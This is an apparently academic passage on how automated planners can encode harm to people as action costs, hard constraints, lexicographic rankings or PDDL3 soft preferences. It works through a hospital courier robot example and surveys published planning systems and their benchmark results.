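Suppose the courier's planner may return any plan that costs at most 1.2 times the optimum. At *w* = 8 the optimum is 18, so the limit is 21.6. A plan that uses one short corridor costs 19 and a plan that uses two costs 20, so both are allowed. The planner would therefore be working correctly if it returned the plan that injures two people.

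To exclude a harmful plan, the harm cost must raise the plan's total above 21.6. Excluding short-short requires 4 + 2*w* > 21.6, so *w* must exceed 8.8. Excluding the plan with one short corridor requires 11 + *w* > 21.6, so *w* must exceed 10.6. If *w* is between these values, the planner may injure one patient but not two.

The 20% margin also grows in absolute terms as the journey gets longer. Take a route with ten legs, each like the courier's. The harmless plan costs 90 and the limit is 108. At *w* = 11, which is enough to rule out injuries over two legs, a short corridor costs 4 more than a long one, so a plan with four injuries costs 106 and is acceptable. Ruling out every injury now requires *w* above 25. A value of *w* that protects patients on one errand may fail on a longer one, even if the corridors, injuries and planner are the same.

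A planner that returns the first plan it finds, without considering costs, ignores *w*. Many planners look for plans with few actions, but every courier plan has exactly two, so this criterion does not favor the long corridors, whatever the value of *w*.

Other planners fall in between. LAMA, which won the 2008 competition's track for planners that need not be optimal, begins with a quick search for any plan and then keeps looking for lower-cost ones until it runs out of time or possibilities. Richter and Westphal (2014) explain in *The LAMA Planner* that the first search uses action costs in its estimates and to break ties. Giving harm a high cost therefore makes a harmful first plan less likely but doesn't rule it out. The protection improves the longer the planner runs, so a robot that has to leave within a second may get very little.

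Planner designers also have reason to give costs less influence on the search. Richter and Westphal found that in some domains LAMA solved far more problems when its search ignored costs. Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011), in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, blame large differences between action costs. A search that always extends the lowest-cost partial plan can get stuck trying huge numbers of very low-cost actions before it tries a high-cost one that the solution needs. In their travel problems, boarding a plane costs 1 and a flight costs 7,000 or 10,000. With more than about eight passengers, LAMA could complete only its first search. A version guided by the number of steps scored 83.0% on the competition's quality measure for these problems, against 70.8% for the original. It also did better on a set of elevator problems but worse on woodworking, where the costs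 differ less.

This matters for harm because a designer who raises the harm cost *w* for a safety margin also widens the differences between action costs. The courier's two actions cost 9 and 10 at *w* = 8, but 9 and 102 at *w* = 100. In a large problem, the wider gap can slow the search that the harm cost depends on. Cushing and colleagues' search still uses costs to discard plans worse than the best one found so far. It reaches the cheapest plan given enough time, but if someone stops it early, the best plan so far may be harmful.

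A hard constraint does not have this weakness. A sound planner returns only plans that meet every precondition and goal, and most planners are meant to be sound whether or not they optimise. If the ban on injuries is a goal or a precondition, a sound planner that is slow, short of time or badly tuned may return a high-cost plan or none, but it will not return a harmful one.

### Whether any price can be justified

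The best argument for pricing harm is that it makes decisions consistent. Suppose the second short corridor costs 6 instead of 2, so that using it saves only 3. At *w* = 5 the robot takes the first short corridor, which saves 7, and avoids the second. Staff who decided case by case might do the reverse, accepting an injury to save 3 and refusing one that would save 7. Swapping those two decisions would save 4 more with the same number of injuries. An optimal planner with a positive price never makes this mistake, because any plan with fewer injuries than the one it chooses has a higher ordinary cost, and any plan with a lower ordinary cost causes more injuries.

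The converse doesn't hold, because a fixed price per act can't single out some reasonable compromises. In the original courier problem, a plan with one injury at a cost of 11 is a compromise between long-long, with none at 18, and short-short, with two at 4. It beats long-long only if *w* is below 7 and short-short only if *w* is above 7, so no price makes it the single best plan. A hospital that would accept one injury on a journey but not a second cannot express this preference with a fixed price per act.

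An alternative is to keep harm and cost separate. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) records one value for each moral consideration and another for cost. Its first stage discards an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the courier example, this stage keeps all three combinations of cost and injuries, including the compromise. A second stage then has to choose among them using something other than a price.

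Putting a price on harm assumes that injuries and minutes are comparable. Katz and Mirkis's *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* uses this assumption to separate two kinds of planning. Net-benefit planning, the kind Benton and colleagues study, subtracts costs from values and so needs a common unit. Oversubscription planning needs no common unit because it looks for the most valuable final state the agent can reach within a fixed budget. In the courier's case, the hospital would set a time limit and ask for the delivery with the fewest injuries. A limit of 18 minutes gives no injuries. A limit of 12 gives one, which is the compromise the hospital could not get by setting a price on injuries.

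If all the corridor times double and the budget stays at 18, only short-short fits, so the robot injures both patients, just as it did with a fixed price. Katz and Mirkis also prove that oversubscription planning is computationally hard in the worst case even when no part of the problem affects any other, while net-benefit planning with the same restriction is easy.

Defenders of pricing can reply that every designer makes this comparison. A designer who closes the short corridors has decided that saving 7 units is not worth an injury, and one who leaves injuries out of the model has in effect decided that it is. But these decisions cover only the case the designer is considering, whereas a price also covers cases that nobody has considered. By choosing 8, the hospital has agreed in advance to an injury whenever causing one would save 9 units, in any corridor and for any patient, and it needs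 a reason for choosing 8 rather than 12.

One way to get the number is to ask people. In Zhong and colleagues' system, a language model proposes rules based on principles such as beneficence or privacy. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5, and the system turns the result into action costs for an ordinary planner. It then displays the new plan beside the plan without the rules, so the user can see what the ratings changed. This is a useful check, but ratings of 5 and 3 only establish which feature matters more. The courier's choice depends on how many minutes an injury is worth, and a person who is confident about the ranking may have no idea what that number is.

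Designers can also infer the price from examples of good behaviour. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem of finding action costs that make a given set of plans optimal. If the hospital's staff always walk the long corridors, and the ordinary costs are known, then any price of 7 or more fits. If they also take a short corridor past a patient when it saves 20, the price is between 7 and 20. More examples narrow the range, but a planner still needs one number, and the examples give no reason to prefer one within the range. If the staff refuse an injury that would save 20 and accept one that saves 7, no single price fits. If the staff were careless in the examples, the inferred price will make the robot careless too.

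## Ranking harm above every ordinary cost

Hospital staff may be unable to choose between a price of 8 and a price of 12 because they think that no saving of time is worth an injury. They want the planner to compare plans on injuries first and to consider ordinary cost only when two plans injure the same number of people. This is lexicographic ranking, named after the dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match. With *k*(π) for the number of harmful acts in a plan and *c*(π) for its ordinary cost, plan π ranks above plan π′ when

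$$k(\pi) < k(\pi') \quad \text{or} \quad \big(k(\pi) = k(\pi') \ \text{and} \ c(\pi) < c(\pi')\big)$$

In the original courier problem, any injury penalty above 7 produces the same plan as this ranking, long-long. A designer who wants the ranking therefore doesn't have to know how many minutes an injury is worth. The penalty only has to be high enough that the planner never chooses a plan with an extra injury to save ordinary cost.

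### A price that is always high enough

Suppose that the robot can reach *S* states, that no ordinary cost is negative, and that no action has an ordinary cost above *c*. Then an optimal planner follows the lexicographic ranking at any price

$$w > (S - 1) \cdot c$$

To prove this, let *k*\* be the smallest number of harmful acts in any plan that reaches the goal, and take a plan with *k*\* harmful acts. If it passes through the same state twice, we can cut the actions between the two visits. The shortened plan still reaches the goal, because what the agent can do from a state depends only on that state. It also still has *k*\* harmful acts, because cutting actions cannot add any and no plan that reaches the goal has fewer. Repeating this gives a plan that visits no state twice. That plan visits at most *S* states, so it has at most *S* − 1 actions and its total cost is at most (*S* − 1)*c*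 + *k*\**w*.

Any plan with more harmful acts has at least *k*\* + 1 of them. Its ordinary cost is at least 0, so its total cost is at least (*k*\* + 1)*w*. It therefore costs more than the shortened plan by at least

$$(k^* + 1)w - \big[(S - 1)c + k^* w\big] = w - (S - 1)c > 0$$

An optimal planner therefore never returns a plan with more than *k*\* harmful acts. All plans with exactly *k*\* have the same harm cost, *k*\**w*, so the planner picks the one with the lowest ordinary cost.

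Without the `injured` facts, the courier has three reachable states and its most expensive ordinary action costs 9, so any harm cost above 2 × 9 = 18 is enough. The true threshold is 7. The bound is higher because the proof uses 0 as the ordinary cost of the harmful plan, but a journey with one short corridor costs 11. Adding the `injured` facts raises the number of states to seven and the bound to 54, without changing the cost of any plan.

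The proof also assumes that harm comes in whole acts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that, in general, no single number can represent a lexicographic order. Its example is a square whose points are ordered by their first coordinate and then by their second. If one number per point could represent this order, the numbers for each first coordinate would span an interval, and none of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more first coordinates than fractions.

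The same difficulty arises for the courier if collisions can be arbitrarily slight. If a collision of severity *h* adds *wh* to the cost, the robot takes the short corridor when 2 + *wh* < 9, or *h* < 7/*w*. At *w* = 700, it still takes the short corridor if the collision's severity is below 0.01, and raising *w* lowers this limit but never to zero. Lexicographic ranking would make the robot take the long route to avoid even the slightest touch, which many hospitals would think excessive.

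### The trouble with very large prices

Designers rarely know how many states a problem has. With 40 facts there can be about a trillion, and if the highest ordinary cost is 9, the bound is about 10 trillion. A planner that stores costs as 32-bit integers cannot count beyond 2,147,483,647. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can hold much larger values but keep only about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 10¹⁷ + 2 as 10¹⁷. If an injury has a cost of 10¹⁷, then after one injury the ordinary cost of the short corridor is lost to rounding, and the planner can no longer use it to break ties.

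A smaller penalty for each harmful act is often enough. If the designer has a harmless plan, any penalty above that plan's ordinary cost works, because every harmful plan then costs more. But finding a harmless plan may take most of the effort. If every plan does harm, the designer has to know the minimum number of harmful acts before setting the penalty this way.

A large cost for harm can also slow the search, as the last section described. Cushing and colleagues measure this problem by ε, the lowest action cost divided by the highest. In the courier problem, ε is 9/21, or about 0.43, at *w* = 19, and about one in a trillion at *w* = 10¹³. *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (2014) models the search as a uniformly branching tree and finds that the number of possibilities to explore grows exponentially with 1/ε. Adding a large enough Towers of Hanoi puzzle with tiny move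 costs to a planning problem will hurt a cost-based search, even if the planner has perfect estimates for the puzzle.

This matters most when some harm is unavoidable, because every plan then contains a high-cost action. If there is a harmless plan at a moderate cost, the high cost of harm matters less because the search reaches the harmless plan first.

A high weight on injuries also may not prevent an avoidable one if the planner is allowed to return a suboptimal plan. Suppose that five injuries are unavoidable and the planner may return any plan costing up to 1.2 times the optimum. If the best plan has ordinary cost *C* and each injury adds *w*, the limit is 1.2 × (*C* + 5*w*) = 1.2*C* + 6*w*. A plan with six injuries is within this limit however large *w* is, as long as its ordinary cost is no more than 1.2*C*.

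A planner can avoid these problems by keeping injuries and ordinary cost as a pair of numbers, adding each separately and comparing injuries first. Adding the same pair to two totals never reverses their order, so the usual methods of searching by cost still work. The planner can also apply the 20% margin to ordinary cost alone and allow no extra injuries. However, the IPC-2008 form of PDDL lets a designer minimize only `total-cost`, so a designer who uses a standard planner usually has to combine the pair into one number.

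*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) translates preferences among ethical features into soft goals in PDDL. A ranking translated into numbers is preserved only if the numbers are spaced suitably. If a planner used the ratings from Zhong and colleagues' system directly as costs of 1 to 5, two violations rated 3 would outweigh one rated 5.

### When one injury is unavoidable

In the earlier example, the closed corridor between the lobby and the ward leaves the robot only long-short and short-short. The table compares four ways of treating the harm.

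| Treatment of harm | long, short | short, short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | rejected | rejected | no plan |
| Price *w* = 8 | 19 | 20 | one injury |
| Infinite price | ∞ | ∞ | either plan |
| Lexicographic ranking | 1 injury, cost 11 | 2 injuries, cost 4 | one injury |

An infinite cost works like a ban while the long corridor is open, because long-long costs 18 and every other plan costs infinity. Once the corridor closes, both remaining plans cost infinity, and the planner may injure patient 1 needlessly. A designer may well choose an infinite cost to express that an injury is worse than any delay, but it removes the difference between one injury and two.

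A price of 8 and lexicographic ranking both give the one-injury plan here. If all ordinary costs double, long-short costs 30 and short-short costs 24, so the fixed price fails again, but the ranking still gives the one-injury plan.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, met the same problem in planning with uncertain results. Their example is a group planning to climb Mount Everest, whose members regard the cost of dying as infinite. Every plan for the climb carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to choose between them. They propose finding the plans with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the one with the lowest expected cost.

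They also prove that a finite penalty for failure gives the same optimal choices once it is above some threshold, but may not at or below it. In one of their examples, the agent can reach the goal with certainty at a cost of 3, or take a half chance of reaching it at a cost of 1. With a penalty of 4 for failure, the gamble has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two options tie.

Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they say a sufficient value is usually easy to guess. A penalty of 500 was enough in all 21 of their benchmark problems, and solving them with this penalty was at least ten times faster than with their algorithm for the ranking. Some of that difference in speed comes from the particular algorithm, but the difference helps explain why designers may prefer a large penalty even when they intend a ranking.

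### Ranking time above penalties

Lexicographic ranking protects people only if harm ranks first. In Tummala and Inclezan's system, an operator can rank time first instead. Their main example is a self-driving car on a simplified map with fourteen locations. Rolling past a stop sign adds 2 penalty points. Running a red light, entering a road marked "Do not enter", moving while a school bus is stopped and failing to stop for pedestrians each add 3. Speeding adds 1 to 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. Driving along a stretch of road takes 5, 10 or 15 time units, depending on speed, and stopping takes 2. The numbers are illustrative, and Tummala and Inclezan would leave the real ones to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

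In ordinary mode, the system minimises penalty points first and time second. In emergency mode it reverses the order. On one route, with a "Do not enter" sign along the shortest way and a stopped school bus along another, the two modes give these plans:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | takes a longer route and stops for the school bus | 0 | 67 |
| Emergency | enters the forbidden road and speeds on all four stretches | 15 | 30 |

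In emergency mode, the system chooses the fastest plan and uses penalty points only to break ties, so no penalty can protect pedestrians. In the fifth test scenario, the car has to drive along two roads, and pedestrians are crossing where the roads meet. Driving at 85 mph and then at 45 mph takes 15 time units, and stopping for the pedestrians raises this to 17. The system would therefore choose not to stop, whether the penalty is 3 points or 3 million.

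Tummala and Inclezan therefore take the rules about pedestrians and school buses out of the ranking. They give these rules a penalty of 50 points, flag that value as high, and add a hard constraint that rejects any plan incurring a flagged penalty. The constraint would work the same way with a different number, provided that no lesser rule had the same penalty. In emergency mode the car now drives at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians and continues at 45 mph, for a total of 17 time units.

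In the plan from an earlier system by Harders and Inclezan, which minimises the number of actions, the car instead drives through the crossing without stopping. That plan takes 20 units on the same time scale, because the car covers the second road at only 15 mph. The new plan is faster, and safer for the people on the crossing. But the car still approaches them at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25, because speeding is an ordinary violation in this model and only the failure to stop counts as harm.

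The flagged penalties matter in ordinary mode too, because ranking them above time does not prevent trade-offs among them. With 3 points for failing to stop for pedestrians and 2 for rolling past a stop sign, the system would endanger the pedestrians once (3 points) to avoid rolling past two stop signs (4 points).

When every option harms someone, as with the runaway tram, a hard constraint against harm rules out every plan. Tummala and Inclezan let the operator replace it with an instruction to minimise flagged penalties before anything else. In emergency mode, the planner then minimises harm first, then time, then ordinary penalties. For the courier with the closed corridor, this order gives the plan with one injury.

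The new system took between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds per traffic scenario, averaged over ten runs, and Harders and Inclezan's earlier system took between 0.6 and 1.8. Most of the extra time went on choosing speeds, and the slowest scenarios had eleven speeds to choose from rather than six. A revised version that ignores rules about actions the car cannot currently perform took between 2.6 and 6.0 seconds. In a second test domain, where an agent moves through rooms with locked doors and fires, the new system took less than half a second and the earlier one between 2 and 4 seconds. These figures do not show how much time ranking adds, because neither system combines everything into a single total.

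### Ranking values without numbers

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, by Grandi, Lorini, Parker and Alami, ranks values without using penalties. Each value is a sentence in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Its operators include G ("always from now on") and F ("at some point"). For example, G ¬injured(patient1) is true of a plan if patient 1 is never injured, a condition that PDDL3 expresses with `always`. The designer sorts the values into sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, with the most important first.

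Values are ranked because they can conflict. If an agent that cannot satisfy all its values may drop any of them, every plan is acceptable, because the agent can drop whichever values the plan violates. Requiring it to drop as few values as possible does not help enough. If the agent can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", it drops one value either way. Putting the two values in sets of different rank ensures that the agent drops the one about the door.

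To compare two plans, the planner first checks which values in Ω₁ each plan satisfies. If both satisfy the same ones, it moves on to Ω₂. If they differ, it can use one of two methods. The first ranks a plan higher only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. The second ranks the plans by how many values they satisfy.

For the courier, suppose each patient's safety is a separate value in Ω₁. With the corridor closed, long-short satisfies the value for patient 1 and short-short satisfies neither, so both methods prefer long-short. If the only value were "nobody is ever injured", both plans would violate it and tie. The methods can differ when each route puts different people at risk. If one route injures patients 1 and 2 and another injures only patient 3, counting favours the second route. The stricter method ranks neither route above the other, because each spares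 someone the other injures. This suits people who think numbers alone cannot justify injuring patient 3, but it leaves the robot without a decision.

*Formal Raising* (2026) gives each ethical property a priority and counts a plan's violations at each level, starting with the highest. Hard constraints come before everything else. A designer records truthfulness and the protection of life separately, with different priorities, instead of writing an exception into the rules such as "lying is allowed when it protects life".

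Where the goal ranks matters as much as the order of the harms. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* treats the agent's own goals as another set in the ranking, and a setting called the degree of morality determines that set's position. In its example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying.

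For a routine delivery, the goals rank third, so the robot asks and waits. For an urgent one, they rank second, so the robot uses the horn. Near the operating theatre it still asks, because avoiding danger outranks even an urgent delivery. The authors recommend limiting the setting so that the goals can never rank first. This is nearly the same as Tummala and Inclezan's emergency mode with the added constraint, where time outranks most rules but not those that protect people.

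For the courier with the closed corridor, ranking harm first can lead to either the least harmful delivery or no delivery at all, depending on where the designer puts the goal. If reaching the ward is compulsory, the robot causes one injury. If reaching the ward is a goal ranked below the patients' safety, the robot stays in the pharmacy and injures nobody.

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, prefer ranks to weights because they want to guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, can never together override an important one, such as safety. Large enough weights would also guarantee this, but they may need to be recalculated when values are added. If there are 20 politeness values with a weight of 1 each, a weight of 21 for safety is enough. With one more politeness value, the two sides tie, and with two more, politeness outweighs safety.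 Ranks don't need to change when politeness values are added.

Ranks also make decisions easier to explain, because there is always one level where the chosen plan did better. However, values in this form are either satisfied or not, so they are poorly suited to harms that come in degrees.

Ranking does not make planning harder in the worst case. Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time. Deciding whether a better plan exists and detecting a moral conflict are both PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as ordinary STRIPS planning. These results are theoretical, and the 2022 paper leaves testing on robots to future work.

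Grandi and colleagues extend the model in the 2023 paper to several agents who share the same ranked values. Their example is a childcare robot distributing toys between two children. In order of importance, each child should have at least one toy, nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and both children should have the same number. If there is only one toy, the robot gives it to one of the children. If equality is ranked first and having a toy last, the robot keeps the toy so that both children have none.

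With several agents, a plan's outcome also depends on what the others do. Grandi and colleagues consider comparing plans by their best or worst possible outcomes. In the toy example, comparing worst outcomes does not distinguish between the robot's plans, because the children can always act together to spoil any of them. Comparing best outcomes does not help when others could do the job. If anyone could empty a bin, an agent that does nothing has the same best outcome as one that empties it. Grandi and colleagues therefore also consider whether the agent would be to blame for a violation.

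### How absolute the ranking should be

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes lexicographic utility as a ladder of moral requirements, in which an agent must satisfy the higher ones before considering the lower ones. This is appealing for killing and serious injury, but much less so for small harms. If the long corridor took 9,000 minutes and the short one caused a bruise, a robot that ranks avoiding any injury above saving time would still take the long corridor and deliver the medicine after six days.

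One response is to let the order depend on the situation, as the emergency modes do. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) develops a general method that combines separate plans for each context into one and prevents the agent from cycling between them. The paper tests the method in simulation and on a mobile robot. The method assumes that the contexts and the order for each have already been specified or can be inferred from expert data, and the paper acknowledges that these choices are ethical as well as technical.

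Another response is to rank some harms above the ordinary cost and include others in it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses a framework in which each rule measures how badly a plan violates it, and the designer decides which rules take priority. Giving all rules the same rank produces an ordinary weighted sum, a strict order produces a lexicographic ranking, and a designer can combine the two. For the courier, avoiding the fracture to patient 2 could rank above everything else, while the bruise to patient 1 still adds 3 to the ordinary cost. The robot would again choose short-long, at a cost of 14, but it would now take the long corridor past patient 2 however slow that corridor became. If the long corridor past patient 1 became quick enough to cost less than 5, the robot would take that one too and injure nobody.

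## Penalties on facts, and how repeated harms are counted

If each harmful act has a cost, the plan's total cost rises every time the robot does harm. A designer can instead attach the cost to a harm fact. A plan may then end with that fact true, but at a higher cost. This makes "nobody was harmed" a soft goal.

In the simplest version, the model has one fact for all harm, `harm-done`. Either short corridor makes it true and no action makes it false. The penalty per fact, written *W*, is a cost that the plan incurs once, at the end, if the fact is true. With *h*(π) equal to 1 if plan π ends with `harm-done` true and 0 otherwise, the total is

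$$c_W(\pi) = c(\pi) + W \cdot h(\pi)$$

A planner that can only minimise `total-cost` cannot include the second term, so the designer has to express the penalty as the cost of some action.

### Collecting and forgoing

Keyder and Geffner do this with a few bookkeeping actions at the end of the plan. The translation adds a fact `normal-mode`, true at the start, and makes it a precondition of every original action. A new action, `end`, has zero cost and replaces `normal-mode` with `end-mode`. No action restores `normal-mode`, so the robot cannot move after `end`.

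The translation then gives each soft goal a dummy goal, which every plan must reach. There are two ways to reach it. `Collect` is free but requires the soft goal to be true. `Forgo` requires it to be false and costs the penalty. For the courier, with *W* = 8, the three actions are:

```
(:action end
  :precondition (normal-mode)
  :effect (and (end-mode) (not (normal-mode))))

(:action collect
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (unsettled) (not (harm-done)))
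  :effect (and (settled) (not (unsettled))))

(:action forgo
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (unsettled) (harm-done))
  :effect (and (settled) (not (unsettled))
               (increase (total-cost) 8)))
```

The fact `unsettled` is true at the start, and the goal becomes `(and (robot-at ward) (settled))`. The long-long plan becomes long, long, `end`, `collect`, with a total cost of 18. The short-short plan becomes short, short, `end`, `forgo`, with a total cost of 2 + 2 + 0 + 8 = 12. The `end` action is needed because without it the robot could execute `collect` in the pharmacy, before it had hurt anyone, and then take both short corridors for a total cost of 4.

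Keyder and Geffner state their model in terms of rewards. Each soft goal *p* has a positive utility *u*(*p*), and the utility of a plan, *u*(π), is the sum for the soft goals it achieves minus its cost. The translated plan π′ costs as much as π plus the utilities that π misses, so

$$c(\pi') = \sum_{p} u(p) - u(\pi)$$

The sum covers all soft goals, whether the plan achieves them or not, so it is the same for every plan. The plan with the lowest cost in the new problem therefore has the highest utility in the old one. If the hospital rewards a harmless delivery with 8, long-long has a utility of 8 − 18 = −10 and short-short has 0 − 4 = −4. Subtracting each from 8 gives the translated costs, 18 and 12. Rewarding the absence of harm by 8 therefore ranks plans the same way as penalising harm by 8, and Keyder and Geffner handle penalties by turning them into rewards for the opposite condition.

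The translation also worked well in practice. The most successful optimal planner, an ordinary version of HSP\*, solved 78 translated problems. Gamer, which had won the competition's track for planners with built-in soft goals, solved 71 of the same problems in their original form. A soft-goal version of HSP\* in that track solved 49. It computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals, which takes a long time, and it also used a different search algorithm from the ordinary version. The translation did not help every planner, as MIPS-XXL solved 55 originals and only 50 translations.

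Among planners not required to find optimal plans, LAMA on translated problems found the best plan in 97 of 110 cases (the paper's text gives 98). MIPS-XXL, the best of three planners with built-in support for soft goals, did so in 34.

Benton and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that a planner built for soft goals beat a cost-based planner on translated problems. Keyder and Geffner offer two explanations. First, Benton and colleagues' translation left the order of the `collect` and `forgo` actions open. Ten soft goals allow more than 3.6 million orders with the same total cost, and fixing one order in advance removes the duplicates. Second, the cost-based planner estimated costs so poorly that it ended up forgoing every soft goal. If the soft goals protect patients from injury, such a planner returns valid plans that injure all of those patients.

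Fixing the order does not solve everything. In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) compared LPRPG-P, which has built-in support for preferences, with seven planners run on translated problems. Five of the seven outperformed LPRPG-P overall. But in a purchasing domain with many soft goals, LPRPG-P scored 18.74 out of 20 for plan quality, while the best of the seven scored 9.68.

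### One fact for all harm

The translation reproduces the totals of the soft-goal problem exactly, but those totals differ from the totals under a price per act.

| Plan | Penalty *W* on one shared fact | Same, *W* = 8 | Price per act, *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long, long | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| one short, one long | 11 + *W* | 19 | 19 |
| short, short | 4 + *W* | 12 | 20 |

At *W* = 8, the robot injures two people if the injuries share one fact and nobody if each act is penalized separately. With the shared fact, short-short and a plan with one injury both incur the penalty once, so short-short always costs 7 less and the robot injures either two people or nobody. It switches from two injuries to none at *W* = 14, where the cost of short-short, 4 + *W*, reaches 18, the cost of a plan with no injuries.

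The threshold is twice as high as for a penalty per act because the penalty on the fact must exceed the robot's total savings over the whole journey. On a route with ten legs like these, taking only short corridors saves 70, so *W* must exceed 70, while a penalty per act above 7 still protects everyone.

Suppose the hospital closes the long corridor on the first leg, so the robot has to injure patient 1 to deliver the medicine. The plan's total cost is then 11 + *W* if the robot takes the long corridor on the second leg, and 4 + *W* if it takes the short one and injures patient 2. The second injury adds no penalty, however large *W* is. Ranking harm above ordinary cost does not prevent the second injury if the ranking depends only on `harm-done`, because both plans make that fact true and the planner then chooses the one whose ordinary cost is 7 lower. With a penalty of 8 per act, the robot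 would injure patient 1 and spare patient 2.

A single fact suits some harms. If the robot reads out a patient's diagnosis in a crowded lobby, reading it out again to the same crowd adds little harm. In the courier example, `harm-done` is a poor fit because it counts injuries to two people as a single harm.

### One fact for each patient

The obvious repair is to go back to `(injured patient1)` and `(injured patient2)` and give each fact its own penalty. Long-long then costs 18, a plan with one injury costs 11 + *W*, and short-short costs 4 + 2*W*, the same totals as with a penalty on each harmful act. The two encodings give every plan the same total whenever each harmful act makes exactly one harm fact true, that fact was false before, and no later action deletes it.

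In PDDL3 the choice between one penalty and several can come down to the position of a word. A designer marks a condition as a preference, gives it a name, and refers to the number of violations in the metric:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost) (* 8 (is-violated unhurt))))
```

The preference itself can take either of these forms:

```
(preference unhurt
  (forall (?p - patient) (not (injured ?p))))

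(forall (?p - patient)
  (preference unhurt (not (injured ?p))))
```

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, explain the difference with tourists who should visit Paris. With "for all" inside the preference, one condition covers everybody, and the count is 1 whether one tourist or all of them miss Paris. With "for all" outside, each tourist has a separate preference, and the count is the number who miss it. In the courier problem, the first form gives short-short at 12 and the second gives long-long at 18. Both forms would read "no patient should be injured" in English.

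A preference can also go into an action's precondition, where it penalizes each act that violates it. For example, if the precondition includes a preference that the short corridor be empty, the robot can still use the corridor, but the plan incurs the penalty each time it does so while someone is standing there.

The designer can also undo the protection by leaving out the name, because Gerevini and Long's language then adds the violation to the metric with a weight of 1. The courier saves 7 on each leg, so it would injure both patients.

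PDDL3 metrics can also rank a preference above time without a very large weight. Gerevini and Long suggest minimising

$$\text{violations} + 1 - \frac{1}{\text{total time}}$$

The last two terms together stay below 1, so no saving of time makes up for a violation, provided that every plan takes at least one unit of time. If corridor costs are read as minutes, long-long scores 0.94 and short-short, with one violation, scores 1.75. But the formula doesn't determine what counts as a violation. If the first long corridor closes and "for all" is inside the preference, short-short scores 1.75 and short-long 1.91, so the robot injures patient 2 needlessly. With "for all" outside, short-short scores 2.75 and short-long still scores 1.91, so the robot spares patient 2.

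### Hurting the same person twice

If the same patient stands in both short corridors, `(injured patient1)` is already true at the second collision. The penalty is therefore counted only once, as with the shared fact, and short-short costs 4 + *W*. The next table gives the number of collisions in the optimal plan at a penalty or price of 8.

| What the total counts | Two patients | Same patient on both legs | Two patients, first long corridor closed |
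|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is harmed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each injured patient | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting collisions gives the most protection here, but it does not always describe the harm better. A patient can die only once, yet if two of the robot's actions would each be fatal to the same patient, action costs count two deaths. One action can also hurt several people. If three patients stand in a short corridor, a penalty of 8 for each patient adds 24, whereas an action cost adds 8 unless the designer triples it. If the patients walk about while the robot works, no fixed action cost will be right.

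A designer who wants to count collisions can add a numeric variable, `injuries`, which each collision raises by 1, and minimise `total-cost` plus 8 times `injuries`. Since every collision adds the same 8, this is again a fixed penalty per act. The counter adds something new only if a condition refers to it. With the goal `(<= (injuries) 1)` and no penalty, the robot causes one injury at a total cost of 11. No fixed penalty per act can make this compromise the only optimal plan.

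Many planners cannot handle such a goal. Three of the six domains in Keyder and Geffner's main test had numeric variables in preconditions, and the ordinary version of Gamer could not run on them. A counter can also be made of facts, one for each level. Gerevini and Long describe a competition domain in which trucks buy goods and deliver them to a depot, with quantities represented as levels instead of numbers. The weights in their example add up to a penalty of 30 if the depot has none of a product, and 12, 10, 8 and 0 at levels one to four.

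For the courier, a penalty of 5 at the level "one injury" and 20 at "two injuries" gives totals of 18 for no injuries, 16 for one and 24 for two, so the robot again causes one injury. Keyder and Geffner's translation can produce the same result without levels, because it allows penalties on combinations of facts. The designer sets 5 for each injured patient and a further 10 if both are injured. Both methods require the designer to decide in advance how many injuries to count. If the highest level is "two or more", a third injury adds no penalty.

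### Penalties for harm at any moment

A soft goal applies only to the final state, so a plan can injure someone and avoid the penalty by treating them afterwards. A soft `always` condition penalizes the injury even if it is later treated. Ceriani and Gerevini translate such conditions into action costs by combining `collect` and `forgo` actions with a permanent "violated" fact for each condition.

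The translation mainly has to determine which actions set that fact. Some actions, such as taking the short corridor, always break the condition, so they gain an effect that sets the fact. Others break it only in some states. For example, a surveillance robot should keep all room doors closed whenever it is outside a room, so leaving a room breaks the condition only if a door is open. The translation replaces this action with two versions, one for when all doors are closed and one for when any door is open, and the second also marks the condition as violated.

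An action that could break 20 conditions would need over a million versions to cover every combination. Ceriani and Gerevini instead create two short actions for each condition, 40 in all. The planner must then run 20 of them, one for each condition, in a fixed order, and a fact called `pause` blocks all other actions until it has finished.

In tests on 60 problems, LAMA and another ordinary planner, Mercury, solved 59 and 58 of the translated versions, while LPRPG-P solved 56 of the originals and an older planner, HPlan-P, solved 21. All the `always` conditions had the same weight and ordinary actions cost nothing, so the tests did not measure how well the planners trade safety against cost.

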